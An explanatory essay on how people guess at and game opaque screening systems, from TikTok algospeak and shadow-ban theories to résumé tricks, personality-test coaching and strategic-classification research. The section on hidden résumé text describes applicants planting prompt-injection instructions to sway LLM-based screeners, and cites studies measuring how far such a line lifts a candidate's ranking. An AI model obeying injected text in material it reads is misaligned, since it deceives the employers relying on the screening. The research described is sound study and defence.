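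The reporters learned which searches Google blocked, but not which videos could carry advertisements. Google said a further check stopped advertisements from appearing on certain offensive videos, but wouldn't explain how that check worked.

### Coded vocabulary

Creators who think a platform penalises a word often misspell it or use a substitute, a habit known as algospeak. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, by Klug, Steen and Yurechko, gives the example of "le$bean" for "lesbian". If the platform starts penalising one spelling, people can invent another, and their followers learn it from context.

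This happened on Instagram after the platform restricted tags that people used to promote eating disorders. A study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, summarised in the university's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), found that users had moved to altered spellings of the restricted tags. In a follow-up, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million posts from the same community and found that altered spellings became more common over time. The three spellings in the title show how a word can move further from the original with each change.

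Posts with altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. The ban may have pushed people into a more harmful part of Instagram, or the people in most distress may have been the most determined to find each other. Chancellor suggested that Instagram let people search for the original tags but show them links to organisations that could help, which would give them less reason to change the spelling.

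People use unusual spellings to evade bans, but Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Codes, including algospeak, can therefore keep spreading after they stop getting past the screener, or even if they never did.

These studies measured how coded language spreads, but not whether it protects a video's reach. A fair test would involve posting many copies of the same video from similar accounts, with each copy randomly assigned the plain word or the coded one. Without such a test, creators can't tell whether a video did well because of the coded word. Coded words may even reduce views, since people who search for the ordinary word might not find the video.

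### What a drop in views can prove

A shadow ban is a reduction in someone's visibility that the platform doesn't tell them about. Platforms do limit the reach of some posts without removing them, but creators usually have only indirect evidence that they have been shadow banned. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a survey of Americans in which 44 percent of those who believed they had been shadow banned had noticed a fall in views, likes or similar figures, and 42 percent had checked their visibility from a second account.

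Many TikTok users believe that the platform hides posts because of who made them. Interviewees in a study by Karizat and colleagues thought it did so based on race, body size, disability, sexuality and class, a folk theory the researchers named the identity strainer. Ungless and colleagues later surveyed 627 British TikTok users and found that people from marginalised groups often felt the platform censored them for posts that broke no rules. The survey can't show how often they were right. Its questions listed very few views as a possible sign of suppression, so anyone with an unpopular video could reasonably have answered yes. But the theory had some basis, because leaked documents had shown that TikTok's moderators deliberately limited the reach of videos by disabled people, among others.

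Ibrahim and Girmay tested a political version of the theory. Every hour for most of April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 TikTok accounts. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or US immigration enforcement. To compare large and small accounts, they divided each video's views by the account's follower count.

In an analysis that pooled all the hourly records, the two sides of the Israel and Palestine debate seemed to have very different reach. The chance of seeing such a large gap if there was no difference was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. The gap disappeared when each account was given a single value, and the same happened for the topic of Trump. There were too few accounts for the topic of immigration to support a conclusion.

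The pooled result was so extreme because it counted the same information repeatedly. A video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so a hundred hourly records add little information to the first. The 173,050 records on the three topics contained about as much information as 960 separate videos. Even those videos came from only a few dozen accounts, and an account's popularity affects everything it posts. To check the method, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly assigned the accounts to sides thousands of times, which removed any real political difference. The pooled test still found a "significant" gap 95 percent of the time. The test that used one value per account found one about 4 percent of the time, close to the expected 5 percent.

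The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. View counts don't rise in proportion to followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic, which the pro-Israeli accounts rarely used. The typical pro-Israeli video had also had more time to collect views, since it was already 128 hours old when the recording began, compared with less than one hour for the typical pro-Palestinian video.

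A creator who compares her view count with a rival's makes the same mistakes with far less data. Her rival may have a different number of followers, post in another language or have posted earlier in the week. Comparing her new video with her old ones avoids some of these problems, but her videos still differ in subject, timing and quality.

The one difference that held up in the audit was that viewers of anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos were more likely to like, share or save them. This may help explain why some creators feel suppressed, since creators whose viewers respond so warmly may wonder why they don't have more viewers.

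However, the audit can't rule out a fairly large difference in reach. If there were no difference between the sides, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account half of the time. The results are compatible with a figure as high as about 75 percent, and the upper limit for Israel and Palestine is similar. The audit also compared groups of accounts, so it can't show whether TikTok limited a particular creator's video. TikTok's own records could show this, but outsiders can't see them.

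### Why false theories last

Chance alone will produce convincing stories of suppression if enough people are posting. Suppose one video in ten flops for no reason anyone can see, and 10,000 creators each post three videos about a war. About ten of them will see all three flop, even though nobody suppressed the videos. Those ten have good reason to complain in public, while the roughly 7,300 who had no flops have nothing to report. Anyone reading the complaints will find ten people with the same experience and may take this as confirmation of suppression.

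Chance can also make a remedy seem to work. If each of the ten now changes something different, such as a hashtag or the time of posting, about nine of them will see their next video do better, because only one video in ten flops.

Popular tricks also get credit for successes they didn't cause. Some TikTok users add hashtags that supposedly push a video onto the "For You" page, the app's main feed. VICE found no proof that this does anything, and explained that the hashtags seem to work because so many people use them. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) found such hashtags on about 15 percent of the videos it sampled. Even if they had no effect, about 15 percent of hits would carry them, so anyone who looked only at hits would find plenty of examples. The study also found that videos with these hashtags had more views and likes than others. But people who use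 them may be more experienced or work harder at being popular, so we can't tell whether the hashtags helped.

A creator could test whether the hashtag affects views by tossing a coin before each video to decide whether to use it. Suppose that two thirds of her videos get between a third and three times her typical views, and that the hashtag raises views by 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level, she would need about 570 videos with the hashtag and 570 without it. At one video a day, that would take more than three years, by which time TikTok would probably have changed its recommender. A hundred creators pooling their videos could finish in less than two weeks, but they would all have to follow the coin toss and report every result, including unremarkable ones. The 2019 testers had an easier job because YouTube gave them a clear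 yes or no for each title.

When rules change, people can be left with theories that are no longer true. Someone who correctly worked out in 2019 that "abortion" lost advertising and "abortions" didn't may have been wrong a year later, but the old advice would still be online. Borrowers had the same problem when FICO reversed its decision to ignore authorized-user accounts and the first announcement kept circulating. Official denials do little to correct such beliefs. One vlogger told Bishop that YouTube insisted nothing had changed even when creators sent it screenshots, and creators who have had that experience may ignore a true denial.

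Theories about what to avoid are especially hard to disprove, because people who believe them stop doing what would test them. A creator who never uses a certain word won't find out that the platform allows it. If her videos do well, she may credit her caution, and if one fails, she can suspect some other word. She loses little by avoiding one more word, so she has no strong reason to check. As the list of supposedly forbidden words grows, creators may give up subjects that the platform never restricted.

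## Copied tricks among job applicants

A creator whose video fails can at least see its view count, but a job applicant often hears nothing. Silence may mean that the screener rejected her, that a recruiter preferred someone else, that nobody opened her application or that the job never existed. In *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 69 percent of US job seekers said they had come across fake job postings.

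Employers also use different screeners, so a résumé that passes one may fail the next. An applicant can't submit several versions to the same employer to see which does best. Asking a recruiter may not help either, since 8 percent of those in Greenhouse's survey had no idea what their own algorithms prioritised. Most applicants who use a trick have therefore copied it from someone who didn't know whether it worked.

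### From keywords to hidden instructions

Older screening software extracted the text of a résumé and looked for words from the job advertisement. Applicants responded by copying those words into their résumés, and some hid extra keywords where software would read them but recruiters wouldn't see them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden lists of skills in résumés from as early as 2019, before screening with language models became common.

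Language models can follow instructions written in ordinary sentences, so when employers began screening with them, some applicants started hiding instructions in their résumés. This is a form of prompt injection, which means adding text to material an AI system reads in order to change what the system does. The trick became popular in 2025 through TikTok videos and Reddit forums, according to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a New York Times report republished by The Star. One 23-year-old saw it on TikTok in July and immediately added a hidden instruction to his résumé. A consultant in London used almost the same flattering phrase, and a recent graduate asked ChatGPT to write hers.

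The matching phrases, like the identical $20,000 loans to insurance agencies in Illinois, suggest that people were reusing a formula rather than working one out from their own results. Zhang and colleagues also found only readable, fairly simple instructions in the résumés, and none of the odd strings of text that researchers produce by having a computer search for whatever sways a particular model.

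### How many applicants hide text

Zhang and colleagues at Duke and other universities studied 196,682 résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ. Their detector first looked for text that a person couldn't see, then used a language model to judge whether that text was meant to manipulate a screener. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent.

The researchers call this a lower bound, but the true share could be slightly lower or several times higher. In a manual check, about 86 percent of the flagged résumés contained manipulative text, which would bring the figure down to 0.9 percent. Most of the others contained harmless leftovers, such as decorative text or fragments of a watermark. The team found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to 3 percent of the résumés that passed.

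More than 90 percent of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords or other professional details, although Duke's announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), described the hidden text as instructions. By the study's percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions. Some applicants may not have known about the hidden text, because they had used a template that already contained it.

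Kingery also reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 percent in the data set that Zhang and colleagues used for their estimate. Both can be true if the number of résumés grew about tenfold. The increase would then come from more applications, not from applicants becoming more willing to cheat. In the study's other data set, which goes back to 2019, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023, reached 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025.

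Other companies have published very different figures.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text that a detector judged manipulative | About 1% |
| Greenhouse's hiring platform | Résumés containing a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

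The survey counted people, while the other three counted résumés. If every job seeker sent 40 applications and 41 percent of job seekers hid text in just one, only about 1 percent of résumés would contain hidden text. But people who doctor a résumé probably send it out more than once, so this can't explain the whole gap between the survey and the other counts. Some of the 1,200 people surveyed may also have misunderstood the question, for example by counting ordinary help from a chatbot.

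ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, which is harder to explain. Some of this text may be harmless, but at hireEZ only about 2 percent of résumés had any text that looked hidden, even before the language model set aside the harmless cases. ManpowerGroup may have different applicants or a more sensitive scanner, or it may scan only certain résumés with AI. The Star doesn't report how the firm chooses which résumés to scan.

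All three companies benefit if employers worry about cheating. HireEZ has built the study's detectors into its product, Greenhouse sells tools for checking that candidates are real, and employers pay ManpowerGroup to find them suitable workers. But this incentive can't explain the whole gap, because hireEZ and Greenhouse also produced the two lowest figures. It may help explain why Greenhouse put the 41 percent figure in a press release.

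### Whether hidden text works

Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got interviews, and they chose not to test the tricks on working screeners because this could have harmed real applicants. One of them, Neil Gong, said in Duke's announcement that the attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence of this.

Some applicants are convinced that hidden instructions work. The graduate who used ChatGPT got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé, then six interviews and a job from about 30 with the hidden text. If the text made no difference, luck would produce a gap this large only about one time in 200. But with so many people trying the trick, a few were bound to see such a gap by luck. She also sent the two batches at different times, perhaps to different kinds of employers.

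The trick backfired for other applicants. The London consultant got five interviews within days, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the hidden text. A recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools finds such text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. Applicants who aren't told why they were rejected may keep using the trick, unaware that it is losing them interviews.

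In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison, which applicants can't do themselves. They asked language models to rank ten made-up résumés for an IT support job, then added a line of self-promotion to one résumé without adding any qualifications. When all ten candidates had the same experience, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the altered résumé up by about four places on average. The largest possible average rise in a group of ten is 4.5 places, so the altered résumé usually came at or near the top. GPT-4o-mini moved it up by only 0.6 or 2.4 places, depending on the wording. When experience varied, the added line sometimes lifted a candidate with five years of experience above one with ten.

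The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick and had almost disappeared once eight of the ten did. This is partly because, even if the eight altered résumés take the top eight places, on average they rise by only one place, while the two honest candidates fall by four. A small average gain therefore doesn't show that the model has become harder to fool.

Baxi and colleagues tested only one job and two models, and the models read the résumés directly. Many commercial systems first sort a résumé into fields such as education and skills, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this step discards many simple instructions. An applicant doesn't know which kind of system an employer uses or how many of her competitors have watched the same video.

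### Shared answers to personality tests

Applicants can learn more when many of them face the same screener. In the 2000s, many American retailers screened applicants with Unicru, an online personality test from Kronos. Newser summarised a Wall Street Journal report that applicants were sharing answers, taking the test for one another and posting answer keys online. A testing expert writing for ERE, a site for recruiters, noted that Kronos tested far more people than any other company, and thought that anyone who used Kronos's answers on another company's test would do disastrously. Neither article shows that the posted keys were right or that they helped anyone get hired.

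Better evidence comes from a nationwide retailer that gave a personality test to 32,311 applicants for management jobs. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011), in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*, noticed that some applicants chose the most extreme answer to every question. This became more common over time among the retailer's own employees but not among outsiders taking the same test, which suggests a rumour was spreading inside the company. Up to 6 percent of applicants answered this way, according to NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012), a post on Landers's blog. Employees who failed and took the test again used the trick more often, and their scores rose substantially. But according to the post, the same trick would produce a very low score on many other tests.

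Employees can ask colleagues what worked, and some employers also give them more feedback than outside applicants get. Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, studied 15,338 applicants for supervisory jobs at a chain of hotels and casinos. Outsiders learned only whether they had passed, while employees also got a three-page report on their results. Among those who failed, the odds of trying again were 4.55 times as high for employees as for outsiders.

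The test measured eight traits, four of which counted towards the result. When 301 people who had failed retook it, typically after ten months, their scores rose on all four of those traits but on only one of the others. Another 56 people retook the test even though they had passed, often because their results had expired, and their answers hardly changed.

Some of this improvement may not be learning, because people who failed on a bad day would probably have done better the next time anyway, just as creators usually do after a run of flops. That rebound should be largest on the traits that counted, because low scores on those traits made people fail. Hausknecht's comparison can't separate this effect from applicants deliberately changing their answers.

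Hogan Assessments' *Can Job Applicants Fake Personality Tests?* describes a study of 5,000 rejected applicants who retook a test after six months. Only 5 percent had significantly different results. Hogan sells personality tests, so it has an interest in this finding, but the results need not conflict with those from the retailer and the hotels. According to Hausknecht, the applicants in the Hogan study all came from outside the company. Such applicants have fewer colleagues to ask and often get no detailed feedback.

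Sharing is more obviously useful for reasoning tests, where each question has a right answer. The dissertation *Test coaching on assessments of cognitive constructs* found that even casual sharing of questions raised scores compared with a control group.

### What people think an AI wants

Freelancers on online platforms get more feedback than most applicants because they can see their own ratings. But Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, describes a rating whose criteria changed unpredictably, so freelancers struggled to understand what determined their success. Their reactions depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen. Those who rely most on the platform have the strongest reason to work out the rating, but also the most to lose if an experiment goes wrong.

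People who already share a belief about a screener can also adapt in the same way without feedback or contact with each other. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. In one study, the researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. One advertisement said an AI would assess the applications, and the other said a person would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those who expected an AI averaged 4.41, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a person.

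The researchers couldn't assign the freelancers completely at random, but they found the same effect in randomised experiments. In one, 1,789 people competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight of their own attributes. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked the analytical attributes higher.

In another experiment, people who described themselves with nobody assessing them averaged 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Small shifts like these can change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would have qualified under an AI assessor but not under a human one.

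The participants acted on a folk theory that AI values analysis over intuition. In an experiment with 2,321 people, Goergen and colleagues asked some to think of reasons their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and those people then presented themselves much as they would have to a human. The theory may well be false for a given screener, and an applicant who plays down her intuition could hurt her chances at a job that requires it. Applicants may also start to look alike because so many share the theory, as Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) points out.

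### When applicants share a writing tool

A shared writing tool can move many applications towards what a screener scores highly, even if none of the applicants has any idea what that is. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) reports that 39 percent of 3,290 job candidates surveyed in late 2024 said they had used AI when applying. More than half of these, or about one in five of all the candidates, had used it to write text for a résumé. Most of them presumably just wanted better prose, but if the employer screens with the same model or a similar one, the new wording may also score higher.

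Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Language models rewrote the summary at the top of each résumé using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for measures of writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the major models preferred their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points, which means they chose it about 84 to 91 percent of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

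A model may prefer AI-written prose in general, not just its own. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones but did not consistently prefer them to those of other models, whereas DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different preferences. But *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also found that the choice of writing tool affected how AI screeners judged applications, regardless of the candidates' quality.

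An applicant who uses such a tool is not necessarily dishonest. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested AI rewrites that improved tone and fluency but added no new skills, which is legitimate presentation. However, even truthful rewriting can leave employers with less information if everyone does it. A letter closely tailored to the job used to show the applicant's effort, but now a tool can produce one for anybody. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, letters that a model wrote for different candidates for the same job had an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for letters written for different jobs.

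Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured the effects of a cover-letter writing tool that Freelancer.com gave to some workers. The workers' letters became more closely tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often than before AI writing tools, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The real effect may be smaller, because Cui and colleagues found that employers began to give more weight to workers' job histories on the site, which are much harder to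 change than a cover letter.

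## Whether secrecy protects a screener

Most people who face a secret screener are responding to a rule they have only guessed at, as job applicants do when they play up their analytical side. An operator may welcome wrong guesses, because someone who changes the wrong thing won't get through. But wrong guesses also make qualified people fail. Theorists have worked out when each effect is larger, and a field experiment in Kenya has measured the value of secrecy with real money at stake.

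### The game with a public rule

*Strategic Classification* models screening as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to cases it accepts and −1 to cases it rejects. A person with features x then chooses the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so she changes her features only if the rule rejects her as she is and she can reach an accepted x′ for less than 2. The operator wants the right answer about her original features, so the model counts every change as gaming and none as improvement.

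Suppose a lender scores borrowers from 0 to 100, they are spread evenly over the scale, and only those who start above 60 will repay. Raising a score takes effort, so borrowers will raise theirs by at most 20 points to get a loan. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone between 40 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, so the lender is wrong about 20 percent of applicants. If it publishes a cutoff of 80 instead, only borrowers who start above 60 will raise their scores enough to qualify, and the lender gets every case right without keeping the cutoff secret.

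For the lender to be this accurate, honest borrowers between 60 and 80 must spend an average of 1 each, half of what acceptance is worth to them, to prove something that was already true. The cutoff must also fit on the scale. If a point cost only 0.04, borrowers could raise their scores by 50 points, and the lender would need a cutoff of 110, which is above the top of the scale.

*Strategic Classification* gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal public rules when costs have a simple form, as they do here, but proves that the problem is NP-hard for general costs. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly right.

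### When people have to guess

Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens if the operator designs such a rule and then hides it. People respond to their own estimate of the rule, written f̂. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the screener's error rate when people respond to their estimate minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the operator would do better to publish.

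Suppose the lender keeps its cutoff of 80 secret and borrowers believe it is 79. They are wrong about only 1 percent of borrowers, but everyone between 59 and 79 climbs to exactly 79 and fails, while those between 79 and 80 think they already pass and do nothing. The lender therefore refuses every good borrower between 60 and 80, and its error rate rises from 0 to 20 percent. If borrowers believed the cutoff was 81, the only good borrowers to give up would be those between 60 and 61, and the error rate would be 1 percent.

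The same mistake can help a lender. If the lender had used a cutoff of 60 and borrowers had believed it was 59, the bad risks between 40 and 60 would all have failed, and the error rate would have fallen from 20 percent to 0. In this example, secrecy helps a lender who hasn't allowed for gaming and hurts one who has.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule never gets anyone accepted whom the same rule would refuse if it were public. If someone guessing at the rule can get accepted by making changes she finds worthwhile, she could make the same changes if she knew the rule. Secrecy can therefore only turn acceptances into refusals. Some of these refusals correct the public rule's mistakes, but they can't correct more mistakes than that rule would have made. So if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the public rule's error rate, it must make the screener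 less accurate.

In one simulation, the price of opacity started at about 50 percentage points and levelled off at about 30 once each person had seen a hundred examples, even though their estimates were almost perfect by then. With 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, it was about 9 points when borrowers had few examples and still about 4 when each had 4,096. When borrowers had few examples, the hidden rule refused about half of the qualified borrowers it would have approved had it been public.

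These simulated borrowers moved just far enough to cross the line they had estimated. Real borrowers might leave a margin for error, which would help the qualified ones. The simulation also judged the lender against Prosper's risk grades rather than repayment. Ghalme and colleagues found an artificial population in which secrecy kept improving accuracy no matter how much people learned, so secrecy doesn't always make a screener less accurate.

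Some people can also guess a hidden rule better than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022) in which groups infer a hidden scoring rule from their peers' features and scores. Suppose a score depends on card debt and length of credit history. Recent immigrants who all have short histories can learn from each other how much debt matters, but not how much a longer history would help. A group with more varied histories can learn both. Even if the rule treats the two groups identically, the results may be unfair because one group knows better how to respond.

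### Revealing part of the rule

An operator can reveal part of its rule. A technology company might tell applicants that its interview covers certain topics, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. In Cohen and colleagues' model, people share the same beliefs about which rule the operator is using. The operator truthfully rules out some of the possibilities, and people then weigh their chance of passing against the effort or expense of changing.

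One of their proofs includes a case where partial disclosure works better than either full disclosure or full secrecy. To adapt it to the lending example, suppose the lender's cutoff is 75. Borrowers think there is a 50 percent chance that the cutoff is 75, and a 50 percent chance that it is one of three equally likely values above 95, which no one near 60 can reach.

| What the lender reveals | Chance borrowers give to 75 | Who climbs to 75 | Lender's errors |
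|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | Those above 65 | Refuses the 5% between 60 and 65, who would repay |
| That two of the higher cutoffs are wrong | 75% | Those above 60 | None |
| The exact cutoff | 100% | Those above 55 | Accepts the 5% between 55 and 60, who won't repay |

The lender has to know what borrowers believe to reveal the right amount. Even then, Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of rules to reveal is NP-hard in general. They do give fast methods for cases where people consider every possible rule equally likely.

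False beliefs can protect a screener even when no public cutoff would. In another of their examples, rescaled here to 100 points, only people at 95 or above are qualified, but everyone is willing to climb up to 50 points to be sure of admission. The best public cutoff is 100, and it wrongly admits the 45 percent of people who start between 50 and 95. Now suppose the cutoff is 100 but people are 90 percent sure that it is 90. Unqualified people climb no higher than 90 and fail. Those above 95 are close enough to 100 to climb the rest of the way and be certain of passing, so the screener makes no mistakes. But 45 percent of all applicants would climb to 90 and then be refused. If they compared results, they would soon stop believing that the cutoff was 90.

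Cohen and colleagues also show that secrecy and disclosure reduce different errors. When the rule is a single cutoff at least as strict as the true standard, full disclosure gives the lowest possible rate of wrongful refusals. Complete secrecy lets through no more unqualified people than full disclosure does, and sometimes far fewer. An operator choosing between them on accuracy therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

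### Responding to past rules

People sometimes know a screener's old rules but not its current one, as when a university publishes last year's admission cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator who adjusts its rule as applicants arrive one at a time. Each applicant responds to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one after it. With γ = 0.5, applicants respond mostly to the last rule or two. With γ = 0.9, they give much more weight to older rules.

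Shao and colleagues prove that an operator who hides the current rule can make about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one who publishes it. That factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Suppose applicants have time either to retake an exam or to take harder courses, and a university that has long rewarded the exam switches to rewarding the courses. With γ = 0.9, the new rule outweighs the old one only after seven applicants. If all seven are qualified, they will retake the exam and the university will wrongly reject them, which it could have avoided by announcing the new rule.

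In other cases the mistakes multiply by k_in, the largest number of different true features that could lead people to submit the same features. Under a public rule, the standard model assumes that people who can't pass change nothing, so the operator sees their true features and can learn from wrongly refusing them. People guessing at a secret rule may make changes that don't help. If at most five different records could lead to the same application, k_in is 5, and the operator can't tell which of the five it wrongly refused. This could also happen under a public rule if people who couldn't pass made pointless changes anyway.

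These are worst-case results for operators whose methods involve no randomness, and they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly. Each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but Shao and colleagues don't prove that the two must ever multiply. The applicants in their model also know every past rule exactly, so the results apply better to delayed disclosure than to a rule that outsiders never see.

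### Picking a rule at random

An operator can also publish several rules and pick one at random for each person. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025, revised 2026) shows that the best mix is never less accurate than the best single rule, and explains when it is more accurate. Suppose a loan is worth 2 to a borrower and the lender uses two rules equally often. Satisfying only one rule is then worth 1 on average. If an unqualified borrower could satisfy either rule at a cost of 1.5, or both at a cost of 3, she would game either rule if the lender used it alone, but she would game neither under the mix. If each rule cost her only 0.5, and both together still cost 3, she would game one of them and pass half the time. A mix also discourages qualified people in the same way, so it helps only if most of the people it deters are unqualified.

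Geary and Gouk tested mixes of two decision trees on data about consumer credit, card fraud and houses. The mix was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree at the level of gaming difficulty that favoured it most. It had no advantage when gaming was very easy or very hard.

They then let simulated people pool their results. Each person reported an outcome, 5 percent of the reports were wrong, and everyone updated their beliefs about which rule was in use. On the card-fraud data, a single hidden tree at first did at least as well as the public mix. Within 100 reports, people had learned enough about the tree to push its accuracy below that of the mix. People who faced a hidden mix learned which two trees were in it but still couldn't know which one would judge them, so its accuracy fell only to what it would have been if the operator had published it.

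A real crowd would probably need more than 100 reports, because the simulated people already had a list of the trees that the operator might be using. Passive observation may not be enough either. Geary and Gouk also tried a model by Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in which people game the screener only if a change would satisfy every rule on a published list. When gaming was easy, people could tell the rules apart only by testing them deliberately.

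Choosing rules at random protects a screener less if people can try again. Someone who satisfies one of two rules has a 50 percent chance of passing on one try, but an 87.5 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries if the operator draws a new rule each time. Two people with identical records may also get different answers, and Geary and Gouk acknowledge that this raises questions of fairness.

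### A field experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya base decisions on small loans partly on how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) cite a Bloomberg report about a scammer who used 30 SIM cards to study one digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. They wanted to know whether a rule that accounts for manipulation could work even if everyone knew it.

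The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app gave people weekly payments instead. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on how people used their phones. In others it rewarded or penalised a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour.

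The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person who earns β for each unit of a behaviour will then change it by β/c, where c measures how hard it is to change. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A standard statistical method produced a rule for guessing income that added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. By these estimates, a typical person who knew the rule would make about one more call and send eleven fewer texts a week. The robust method accounts for such reactions when choosing the weights. It cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.107 cents, left the reward for calls almost unchanged and ignored incoming texts.

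In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income or above-average intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned people to the standard or the robust rule, and either showed them the formula or kept it hidden. People who saw the formula also got sliders for working out their pay (Björkegren et al. 2026, online appendix). Once someone had seen the formula for a characteristic, the researchers never gave her a hidden rule for it.

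The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics, averaged over all characteristics.

| | Hidden rule | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The public robust rule's error was only 9.3 percent above the hidden standard rule's, so Björkegren and colleagues calculate that the robust method removed 59 percent of the error added by disclosure. Their model had predicted a larger error for the public standard rule, $7.78.

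Secrecy helped, since both rules had smaller errors when people didn't know them. People who had to guess the formula often guessed wrong. About 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour reduced their pay, compared with about 26 percent for people who knew the formula, although many of the individual estimates are imprecise.

But the experiment gave people little chance to learn a hidden rule. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and people found out what they had earned only after it ended, whereas the man with the SIM cards had months. The experiment therefore measures how much secrecy helps before people have had time to learn from their own and each other's results. The figures might also be quite different for a screener that predicts well, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence.

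### The legal dispute

Legal scholars disagree about how much the risk of gaming should count when people ask an operator to disclose its rule. Bambauer and Zarsky object that most of the debate proceeds as if people wouldn't change their behaviour in response to a screener. Gaming can make decisions less accurate and favour people with the money or knowledge to do it well. On their account, secrecy is easiest to justify when people can change a proxy with little effort or expense, without changing the key characteristic behind it. But operators can also respond in other ways, such as switching to different proxies, and these responses also affect accuracy, fairness and people's autonomy.

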